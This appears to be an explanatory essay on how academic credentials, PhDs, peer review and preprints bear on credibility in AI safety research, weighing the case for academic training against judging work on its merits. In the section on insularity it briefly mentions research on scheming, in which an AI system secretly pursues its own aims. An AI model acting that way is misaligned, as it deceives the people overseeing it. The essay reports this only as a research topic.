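# Academic credentials and credibility in AI safety research, and the routes into the field without them

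## What academic credentials certify, and who relies on them in AI safety

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its largest part is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An academic credential is a formal mark of standing from an academic institution, such as a PhD, a university post or a peer-reviewed publication. In most sciences, researchers need credentials to find work and have their ideas considered, but AI safety developed differently. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside academia, in 2000. Until recently, most academics dismissed the subject. People in the field,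 their funders and their critics still disagree about how much credentials should count.

Researchers do not fully agree on what AI safety covers. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. They find that researchers and organisations often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. The definition matters for credentials because a discipline's boundaries help determine whom the public regards as an expert and whom governments consult. A professor who has studied algorithmic discrimination for twenty years is a senior figure under the broad definition but a newcomer under the narrow one. Most of the debate about credentials concerns the narrow definition.

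### Where the research takes place

Four kinds of institution employ AI safety researchers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, have safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on ways to use a model without harm even if it is unsafe. The UK government has its AI Security Institute. Universities with safety research groups include Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cambridge. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the jobs into research leads, who choose the questions and direct projects, and contributors, often research engineers, who build and run the experiments.

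Universities laid the foundations of modern AI but cannot afford to build the newest systems. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 takes more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep their best models closed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them.

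Academic work on safety has grown all the same. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, is based on a language model's reading of the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with NeurIPS still to come. The researchers also searched the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve for links to a listed set of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and found links in only 150. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of such links, but even so, most of the growth comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

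The count leaves out reports, workshop papers and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Some topics that safety organisations care about are almost absent from it. Control, which Redwood Research works on, accounts for nine papers in eight years. Mainstream machine learning and the dedicated safety organisations therefore overlap less than the headline figure suggests. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social science PhD students, mapped who wrote with whom on 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were the most central in that network, while the company labs were insular despite their large output.

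### What a PhD consists of

A PhD candidate spends several years on one supervised research project and has to make an original contribution to knowledge. The *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from QAA, the UK's quality agency for higher education, describes how universities assess candidates. At regular intervals, often once a year, candidates have to show that they are fit to continue, normally before an assessor other than their supervisor. At least two examiners, including at least one from outside the university, normally write separate reports on the final thesis and then question the candidate in person. Most examiners look for original work good enough to publish in a peer-reviewed outlet. The university awards the degree on their recommendation.

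The median computer science doctoral graduate of 2024 in the United States had spent 5.7 years on the programme and was 30.4 years old, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table of US government statistics. American candidates usually also sit a qualifying examination partway through. The Computing Research Association (CRA) follows a fixed group of 63 North American departments and similar units. Among their 2025 doctoral graduates from US universities with known jobs, 61.4% went into industry, so companies are the main audience for the degree in computing.

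A PhD certifies that examiners with expertise in one topic once judged that the holder could answer a research question and defend the answer. Nobody re-examines the holder later or in a different subject. The training also varies a good deal. 80,000 Hours warns that how much a student learns depends on the supervisor, and that students find it hard to identify a good one in advance.

### Conferences, journals and preprints

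Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. In machine learning, most peer review happens at the big conferences. Under the procedure in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors submit a main text of up to nine pages with their names removed. Anonymous reviewers then assess it. The authors may respond but may not revise the paper at this stage. After a discussion, an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, makes the initial decision with a more senior chair. NeurIPS later publishes the reviews of accepted papers.

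NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gives 6 May as the submission deadline and 24 September as the date authors learn the outcome, twenty weeks later. The three main conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

Acceptance at a conference such as NeurIPS means that several anonymous reviewers and a chair found the paper sound and interesting enough. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code and data, but reviewers don't have to look at them. Reviewers also aren't told the author's degree or employer, so a person without a PhD can earn this credential on nearly equal terms. The terms aren't fully equal because authors may post a version with their names on it online beforehand. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for that version, but a reviewer who finds it by accident continues to review the paper.

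Journals have no annual deadline. An editor can ask for changes and send the new version back to the same reviewers, which suits long or difficult papers better. When NeurIPS (2026) announced a track for work of this kind, it listed 88 papers from three journals, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it, usually on the server arXiv. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission belongs in its subject area, but not that it is correct. Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address at a reputable academic or research institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field must endorse them. The endorser vouches that the paper suits the field and need not verify the results. Library Learning Space (2026) attributes the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions.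 Newcomers now depend less on a university address and more on knowing someone in the field.

A second rule probably affects AI safety more than most other areas of computer science. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Much safety writing is argument about systems that nobody has built yet, which can look a lot like a position paper. Authors who want to avoid the delay can post on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where readers can criticize their work in the comments after publication.

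### Training and signalling

A PhD can train someone to run a research project. The degree can also serve as a signal, which is anything a reader or employer uses to estimate a quality they cannot check directly. Either can happen without the other. A student who leaves after four years without a thesis has most of the training but no degree. Another student, already a capable researcher at 22, may learn little and still earn a title that leads to opportunities.

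An example with invented numbers illustrates the second job. Suppose that 100 people apply for a research post and 20 of them could do it well. Twelve of those 20 hold PhDs, and so do 12 of the other 80. An employer who picks at random has a one in five chance of getting an able researcher, which rises to one in two if the employer picks only among the PhDs. The degree helps that employer even if no candidate learned anything while earning it, because able applicants in this example are more likely to have one (60% against 15%). If the two rates were equal, the degree would be useless as a signal. Picking only among the PhDs also excludes the eight able applicants without a doctorate.

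80,000 Hours values a PhD as both training and a signal. It says the main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and adds that a PhD, or "being the sort of person that could get one", helps to show that an applicant is a good fit. Much of the selection happens before the training begins. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant to one of the top 20 machine learning programmes probably needs to have published something like a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author.

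The guide also reports that the vast majority of research leads hold PhDs. Doctoral training may have made them good at leading research, employers may have insisted on the degree, or people who want to direct research may tend to do doctorates. The figure fits all three explanations, and the practical advice differs with each. If the training matters, any substitute has to supply years of supervised practice, but if the degree matters mainly as a signal of ability, a good test lasting a few weeks could replace it.

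Peer review can likewise improve a paper through reviewers' criticism, and readers who cannot judge the paper themselves can treat its acceptance as a signal of its quality.

### Who has to decide whom to believe

The less an audience can check for itself, the more it relies on signals such as credentials. Employers can check a good deal, at least when they hire engineers, because they can watch candidates work. Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test, that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview for its research engineer role. A hiring manager at Anthropic told 80,000 Hours much the same about people who could fix a very serious bug in a major software library. Neither test involves a degree. Judgement about which questions deserve a year's work is harder to observe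 in an interview, so employers hiring research leads rely on a record of past research, which a doctorate is one way to acquire.

Funders have to judge work that has not been done yet, using the proposal, the applicant's earlier papers and the opinions of people they trust. The largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Much of the field lives in the Bay Area and London, where knowing people personally partly takes the place of a degree. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, described an unknown applicant as "a random person from the internet" whom somebody has to vet, when he was recruiting for a small team of his own.

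Other safety researchers can check work most thoroughly because they know the subject, can rerun published code, and argue in public on the forums. But their time and access are limited. If a result depends on a company's unreleased model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

Machine learning academics outside AI safety have the same technical skills as safety researchers but much less reason to use them on safety papers. They can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they don't have time to read every paper, so they use publication at a conference they respect to decide which ones to open. Many also start out distrusting the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A paper at a venue they know can overcome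 that distrust in a way that a forum post cannot.

The public and policymakers can check almost no technical claims themselves, so they rely on titles, institutions and whether experts seem to agree. Governments can partly solve this by hiring people who can check, as the UK has done with its AI Security Institute, but voters can't. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Transformer, the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. Peer review, credentials and long training help earn that trust, and a field without them may not get it.

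### Three positions

Some people argue that AI safety needs academic training and academic scrutiny. They say that a doctorate teaches habits of care that people rarely pick up alone, and that review by strangers catches mistakes a close community tends to overlook because its members often share funders, friends and assumptions. They think outsiders have good reason to discount research that lacks both.

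Others answer that only the work should count, because whether an argument is valid or code reproduces a result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Anonymous review rests on the same principle. People who hold this view see the degree as a stand-in for quality that readers can ignore once they can inspect the work, and they point out that it takes five or six years.

The remaining position is that busy readers do need signals of credibility, but the field can issue better ones itself. Fellowships, which are paid research placements of a few months under an established researcher, already do this. MATS, the largest mentored programme, now admits applicants at a rate nearly as low as Harvard's. The Alignment Forum also certifies people. An author becomes a member only by gaining "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. These marks carry weight with employers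 and funders who know the programmes, but an academic or minister who does not must first decide whether to trust the people who award them.

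## The case for academic training and outside scrutiny

Supporters of academic standards in AI safety make two independent arguments. The first is that several years of supervised research teach a capable graduate to direct research. The second is that a community that trains, funds and cites its own members needs judges from outside. Academic training and outside review don't always go together. A researcher without a degree can get outside review by sending every paper to NeurIPS, whose reviewers don't see authors' names, while one with a doctorate may write only for a forum where friends reply.

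### How a research lead learns to choose questions

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the case for academic training. It mainly presents the views of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that develops new lines of alignment research. Gleave recommends a doctorate for future research leads, who have to tell good research ideas from bad ones, and counts such people among the field's main shortages. Gleave doesn't recommend one for most people in the field, because someone who wants to become a strong engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team, and jobs in communications, project management and operations make little use of the degree.

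Gleave argues that supervision gives students faster feedback. Testing a research idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone gets results on about two ideas a year. An experienced supervisor can tell almost at once whether an idea looks promising and explain why, so a student who brings one idea a week gets around 50 judgements a year. Each judgement is a forecast, so it is worth less than an experimental result and is only as reliable as the supervisor who makes it. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the opinions of many good researchers, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. He sees it as a sign of progress when a student starts to disagree with the supervisor.

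University supervisors also have a reason to help their students, because they gain standing when those students publish well and find good jobs. Students can usually count on three to five years of funding, which Gleave thinks is long enough to try at least two ambitious projects that might fail.

Gleave finds the usual alternatives weaker. Independent researchers, who work without an employer or university, have freedom but by default no mentor. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are no substitute. Lacking a mentor matters less where experiments give quick answers, as in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally. Research engineers at companies have experienced colleagues, but managers often set their agenda. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas and fairly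 junior staff.

This argument depends mostly on mentoring, which is also available outside universities. A fellowship that provides an hour with an established researcher every other week meets Gleave's minimum. But PhDs last longer, and most fellowships run for six months at most, which is about the time he allows for testing a single idea. Gleave says he would welcome better ways to train research leads, but he defends the PhD as the best current option.

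### Baselines, seeds and sceptical readers

A PhD also teaches routine habits that students can learn without a brilliant supervisor. Replying to critics of the essay, Gleave listed comparing a new method with a baseline, repeating each experiment with several random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. A baseline is an existing method tested under the same conditions. Random seeds are numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting point. A confidence interval gives a range of values reasonably consistent with the data.

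An example with invented scores shows why these habits matter. A researcher trains a model five times with an existing method, changing only the random seed, and the scores average 70. Five runs with a new method score 65, 69, 71, 73 and 77, an average of 71. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 65 to 77, so the new method may be no better than the old one. A researcher who ran the new method only once and happened to get the 77 would report a gain of seven points.

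Gleave said that safety work often lacks these basics when its authors have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. This was his impression rather than a count. He also implied that a good mentor outside a university can teach the same habits.

Researchers who work within a small group find it harder to learn to write for outsiders. PhD students have to publish, so they learn to write conference papers and defend them to readers who don't already share their concerns. Gleave thinks this gets research noticed beyond an author's colleagues and LessWrong readers. It also helps persuade other machine learning researchers that safety matters.

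### Bad supervisors and other concessions

Some critics of doctoral training think it can do harm. In their view, many programmes teach poor methods, reward writing that obscures more than it explains, encourage possessiveness about ideas and sometimes create incentives for fraud. They conclude that almost any other job is better preparation than a PhD under a supervisor who doesn't do clear and honest research.

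Gleave agreed that some research groups put publishing first and brush aside results that others can't reproduce. He advised applicants to read a supervisor's work closely and ask current students hard questions before accepting a place. But he rejected the conclusion, arguing that students also learn from classes, fellow students, postdocs and peer review, and that most of the people he had seen work under flawed supervisors became fine researchers. He added that this might be largely because universities admit able people to begin with, and the same doubt applies to his whole case.

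Gleave and colleagues also concede that many PhD students suffer from poor mental health, often with little support, though they suspect that things may be as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits. They say that working as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than doing a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody studies safety. They estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which makes the plan unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner.

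Gleave's most important concession is that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether its success would make AI safer. Unless people in their department care about alignment, students have to learn this elsewhere. Gleave suggests safety conferences, shared offices in the Bay Area and London, and internships with safety teams. Part of a research lead's training therefore happens in the community that other critics call insular.

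### How career advice changed

Career advisers used to recommend the doctorate more broadly. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Jan Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's small safety team, in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Leike said that employers usually required a PhD to hire someone as a researcher. His team wanted more people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience, but too few of them were interested in safety. He advised students to publish a paper before applying, to choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one, and to turn to safety research once they felt confident of their skills, perhaps in the later years of the degree.

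Leike also thought that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early tended not to succeed. He allowed for exceptions, such as Google's residency programme, students who left a PhD midway for a company, and research engineers. He cared about the "package of a number of related skills" that a PhD usually provides.

An older career review from 80,000 Hours, since replaced, gave similar advice, describing a machine learning PhD at a good university as the usual first step towards technical safety work. The reason was that academic centres and DeepMind offered a large share of the best positions, and their research posts were likely to require the degree. Engineers could do a master's or train in industry instead. None of the three people in the review's examples had completed a PhD. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler had left PhD programmes to work on AI, and Chris Olah had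 no degree.

In the later guide from 80,000 Hours, the advice on PhDs depends on the role. A PhD is "practically the default" for aspiring research leads, although contributors can also become leads, and some large companies no longer distinguish clearly between the two jobs. For engineering-heavy roles, there are often better ways to prepare than a PhD. In theoretical research, a PhD in mathematics or computer science is common among industry researchers and almost compulsory for an academic post. Even so, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, said it would consider people with no research background.

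80,000 Hours also thinks forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive should matter less than Gleave suggests. Students can do useful safety research during a PhD and leave if the outlook changes, and a path that suits the person probably matters more than the years saved. The guide and Gleave's essay agree about research leads, but they are not independent sources, because Gleave reviewed the guide.

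In the early 2020s, according to Rohin Shah, a member of DeepMind's safety team, DeepMind formally required research scientists to have a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. It was willing to hire self-taught people as research engineers. OpenAI did not officially separate the two jobs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had hired people without an undergraduate degree.

People who knew these companies disagreed about what the pattern meant. Some said that engineers at DeepMind found it difficult to lead projects because of their job title, but Shah could name two engineers on safety work who were doing so. He thought that people with PhDs usually led research better, so a company that dropped the formal requirement and assigned roles on ability alone would end up with much the same result.

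### A community that trains and funds itself

The second argument would hold even if every researcher were perfectly trained, because well-trained people can still share blind spots. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues examined the community as a whole in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published the study's abstract when it announced a talk by Ahmed. In the abstract, the researchers trace the field to overlapping communities interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and risks to humanity's survival.

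Ahmed and her colleagues analysed four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models on the community's recommendation, and then reads the safety research that other members post. The student can do all this without meeting a sceptic. Members also move into companies, universities and policy organisations, so the ideas reach people who have never heard of the forums.

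Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about her reasons for the study. In 2022 the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through a new fund, and Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect an already close-knit community. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from a term's teaching without looking into the ideas behind the funding. If so, funding can also compromise outside judges, since a professor may hesitate to criticise a field that pays for their research time.

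Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe the AI safety community and chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth. Their study therefore doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Established disciplines also train their own students, and their researchers fund each other through peer committees and cite their friends.

The study itself appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected to criticism of the computing community, and that the editors wanted a more supportive process. Safety researchers who keep to their own forums could similarly argue that reviewers outside the group didn't accept the premises of their work.

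Transformer reports more concrete signs that the field is closed to outsiders. A small circle of donors funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from leading AI companies and from funders in the same network. Transformer also reports that a group of researchers criticised research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared it with the attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. They pointed out that a small set of overlapping authors, already convinced that very powerful AI was near, had written most of the papers on scheming. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter standards of evidence.

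Checks inside companies don't replace outside scrutiny. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before release as part of a large review process. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and few were about rigour. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts come from unnamed sources and concern a single company, but an academic reviewer would not have the company's reasons to prefer one conclusion over the other.

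### Publishing for strangers

In *Publish or perish* (2023), the Montreal professor David Krueger criticizes safety researchers who avoid academic venues. He means people outside both universities and the big companies, whose ideas circulate largely on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and within effective altruism. He condenses several conversations in which they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that nobody had the time or the wish to learn. Krueger answered that they were missing people they didn't know who had useful expertise, and that they could learn to write papers or hire help. He concluded that they lacked an incentive to do so, and that funders should perhaps support only those who produced work that outsiders could read and assess.

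Krueger added a more cynical explanation, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a line of research. People who want to work on it have to approach the insiders, and more skilled competitors don't show that the work is wrong or out of date. Other researchers found this implausible. They said that anyone can read the forums for free, while many journals charge for access, and that an idea that appears only on LessWrong is easier to take without credit. One suggested a simpler motive: people exaggerate how much work academic writing takes because they find it boring. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of the behaviour, not accusing anyone of bad intentions.

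A full-time alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience raised a more serious objection. The researcher argued that turning results into conference papers could halve the other useful work that some people do, and that the loss could be greater if it changed which projects they chose. Thousands of academics already depend on publishing for their funding, so a dozen more would add little. The researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, but believed that far more neuroscientists knew these ideas than would have if the same hours had gone into journal articles. Some academics had said that nobody except their collaborators and referees had ever read their papers as closely as this researcher had.

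Krueger's supporters replied that authors are the wrong people to judge whether the extra work of publishing is worthwhile. The author does that work, but most of the benefit goes to others who can build on it, so individuals will publish less than the field needs even when each of them reasons correctly. The supporters also thought that authors easily mistake their own work for progress when a reviewer would quickly notice that it repeated earlier research or had obvious gaps. Transformer reports the same complaint from specialists in language processing, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream conferences. One supporter conceded that the neuroscience researcher managed well without journals, but only through an unusual amount of direct contact with academics. Most people don't make that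 effort, and a reviewer is the nearest substitute.

Many safety researchers also reply that academics had years to examine the subject and declined. Krueger himself told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". The main machine learning conferences accepted hardly any safety papers in 2019, so an alignment researcher who submitted work then would probably have had reviewers who knew little about the subject and had little interest in it. This is a convincing explanation of how the field grew up outside universities.

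A shortage of qualified reviewers is a much weaker reason to avoid peer review than it used to be. Academic conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, mostly from authors with no visible link to the dedicated safety organisations. That gives the field a large pool of reviewers who know the subject and don't depend on its usual funders. But research on control, which these conferences have barely published, would still struggle to find qualified reviewers, as would theoretical work on systems that don't yet exist.

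### What insiders count as mistakes

Some people at the centre of the field share these worries. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked each of them whether the safety community had made any big mistakes. Eight said it was too insular, nine that it had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, and four that too many members adopted the opinions of a few leading figures.

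The eight meant different things by insularity. Only two asked for more contact with academia. They accepted that posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum spreads research faster, but thought that posts were less reviewed and, on average, worse. Two regretted the dismissal of AI ethics, although AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want independent audits and more testing. Two objected to jargon that puts newcomers off, and two wanted the field to learn from other disciplines. Ajeya Cotra criticised secrecy, for example at MIRI, where researchers withheld results for fear of helping companies build more capable systems. McLean goes further, arguing that a group that keeps its results secret has probably had little criticism from people who think differently, so its results are less likely to be good.

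McLean did not raise every topic with every interviewee, so the other nine may or may not have agreed. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and had no obvious wish to discredit the field, which makes their criticism more striking. But they were not a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, published the study, and both Gleave and Krueger were among the 17. The essay on PhDs, the complaint about publishing and the interviews therefore come partly from the same few people.

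Evan Hubinger, another of the 17, defended MIRI's theoretical approach. He said theory was the best method available when its researchers did much of that work, because no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. He now thinks the best work is all experimental. Reviewers at a machine learning conference can assess such experiments.

Gillian Hadfield said that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult the social sciences. They tend to assume a fixed set of values on which everyone could agree, whereas social scientists think norms arise from how people interact and change as their behaviour changes. Reviewers would be less help with this problem, because a reviewer trained in machine learning could easily share the mistaken assumption and pass a paper that relies on it.

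## The case for judging the work and not the degree

The opposing view is that readers who can examine an argument should do so and then disregard who made it. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a general essay about evidence, sets out the reasoning, and dozens of later forum posts link to it.

### How checking replaces reputation

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should believe the geologist. If both present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, a listener who can follow them has little reason left to prefer the geologist. But if two speakers have the same credentials and only one has a good argument, the listener should still strongly prefer that speaker.

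He explains the difference with the example of a sprinkler that runs only at night, for a tenth of the night, and makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Given only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. The chance rises to 90% if we know that the sprinkler is on, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

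Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who already knows the arguments learns nothing more about whether the claim is true from the expert's belief. Yudkowsky writes this as P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

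Readers rarely have a complete argument, but a partial check can still outweigh a reputation. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of results from authors with credentials are true, compared with 30% of results from other authors. A replication, meaning a repeat of the experiment by someone else, succeeds for 90% of true results and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 results from authors with credentials, 600 are true and 400 are false. Replications succeed for 540 of the true results and 40 of the false ones, so 93% of the successfully replicated results (540 of 580) are true. For other authors the figure is 79% (270 of 340), which is higher than the 60% for unreplicated results from authors with credentials.

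| What the reader knows | Author with credentials | Author without |
|---|---|---|
| No replication yet | 60% | 30% |
| One success | 93% | 79% |
| Two successes | 99% | 97% |
| One failure | 14% | 5% |

Two successful replications shrink the credibility gap from 30 percentage points to two. Even one replication attempt matters more than the credential, because an outsider's result that has replicated once is far more credible than a credentialed author's result that failed to replicate.

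The credential is still somewhat informative in this example. After two successful replications, the outsider's result is more than three times as likely to be wrong as the credentialed researcher's (2.8% against 0.8%), which could matter if a company relied on it to keep a dangerous system safe. The second replication also counts in full only if its errors are independent of the first's, because two teams that run the same faulty code can both confirm a false result.

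### Readers who can't check

Yudkowsky limited his claim to listeners who know enough to follow the technical case, since others may be impressed by a technical argument but can't evaluate it. He also admitted that authority always carries some weight. An established expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that a newcomer has missed, and judging one step of an argument may take decades of experience. On a question about probability, he would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself. But he relied on the algebra when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, writing that "algebra trumps authority".

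A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin objected that people seldom present full technical cases to audiences able to follow them. Even when they appear to, the published argument is often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people give authority too much weight when they can partly evaluate an argument themselves. Seventeen years later, another commenter said that much of the public now gives authority too little weight. Popular cranks often debate better than experts, and their audiences wrongly think they understand the subject. One flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it.

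Each rule suits a different audience. A machine learning researcher reading a safety paper with published code is close to Yudkowsky's ideal listener. A minister who hears two confident technical speakers would do better to ask what most specialists think.

Even a qualified reader can be unable to judge research when its data is secret. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called that evidence proprietary and said it could have helped competitors. A sceptic complained that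 the report was missing too much, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Readers outside Anthropic therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which depends on the company's cooperation for access. Knowing that a researcher has a doctorate would help them very little with that decision. They need to know what the researchers saw and how free they were to report it.

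Other claims can't be tested when people first make them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident in a fast take-off, in which AI moves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The post says that the arguments had significant gaps, that supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible objections, and that a number of people changed their minds after others published the case for a slower take-off. It doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against a fast one. A reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the argument and still become overconfident, and would have learned more from hearing determined opponents than from knowing who had a degree.

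### No academic field for the core problems

Some alignment researchers also object that no journals, conferences or professors are organised around what they see as the core problems of alignment, so a student who publishes well has shown only that reviewers valued work on related questions. They compare machine learning to physics before Newton, when even the best training in existing methods would have been poor preparation for finding the right theory.

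On this view, the pressure to publish also steers students away from the hardest questions. A student can write up a small pattern in a model's behaviour within months, while a search for the underlying structure may yield nothing publishable for years. Funders can't easily solve this with special grants for exploratory PhDs, because they reasonably want a supervisor's support and a technical plan, and nobody can write a plan for an approach that doesn't exist yet.

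*How to become an AI safety researcher*, a post based on interviews with eleven people, makes a milder version of this argument. It says people often call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no established frameworks or agreed body of facts. But some topics, such as robustness and safety work on language models, are closer to mainstream research and fit its methods better.

The objection is therefore much stronger for theory than for experiments. Publishing at academic conferences is a reasonable measure of success for researchers who test how models fail. But a funder who ignores theorists' publications has to rely on the opinions of established alignment researchers, and 80,000 Hours notes that people in the field strongly disagree about which approaches will work. Some of the critics concede that a PhD in mathematics or philosophy could help if the supervisor didn't insist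 on publications, though they expect such positions to be rare.

In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, an Anthropic co-founder with no degree, argues for looking beyond established fields by comparing researchers to investors. They can work on what everyone agrees is important, which brings a useful result slightly sooner, or try to "beat the market" by working on something that others undervalue. Olah did the second when he set out to understand the inside of neural networks, which very few people were then studying. An academic record is a weaker guide to this kind of work because it partly reflects what other researchers already value.

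### The costs of a PhD

The choice between judging the degree and judging the work matters more because a doctorate takes years to earn. According to NCSES, the American computer science doctoral graduates of 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from starting graduate school and eight years from earning a bachelor's degree. Seventy per cent of them had also earned a master's degree. These figures omit the years spent by students who left without a doctorate.

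The financial cost is mostly lost pay, since 87% of these graduates received help with tuition. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Someone who turned down that salary for a PhD of median length would give up about four and a half years' worth of it. Most applicants have no such offer and give up less. But 80,000 Hours says that even small organisations and nonprofits pay strong technical researchers competitive wages, so choosing safety work over a PhD doesn't usually mean accepting a student's income.

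People who want to reduce the risks from AI may care more about the work they could have done in those years. They lose less if they can study safety during the degree. 80,000 Hours warns that students easily become tied to a topic they don't believe in. Alex Turner, one of the eleven people interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, was already doing a PhD in AI when he decided that safety mattered most. He had to change his research topic and supervisor. Vael Gates, who studied neuroscience at Berkeley, became interested in AI safety but did only one technical project on it, which was not part of the main thesis. Gates later had to "make up a job" that combined AI safety with social science.

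A student whose degree depends on conference papers has to work at the pace of conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

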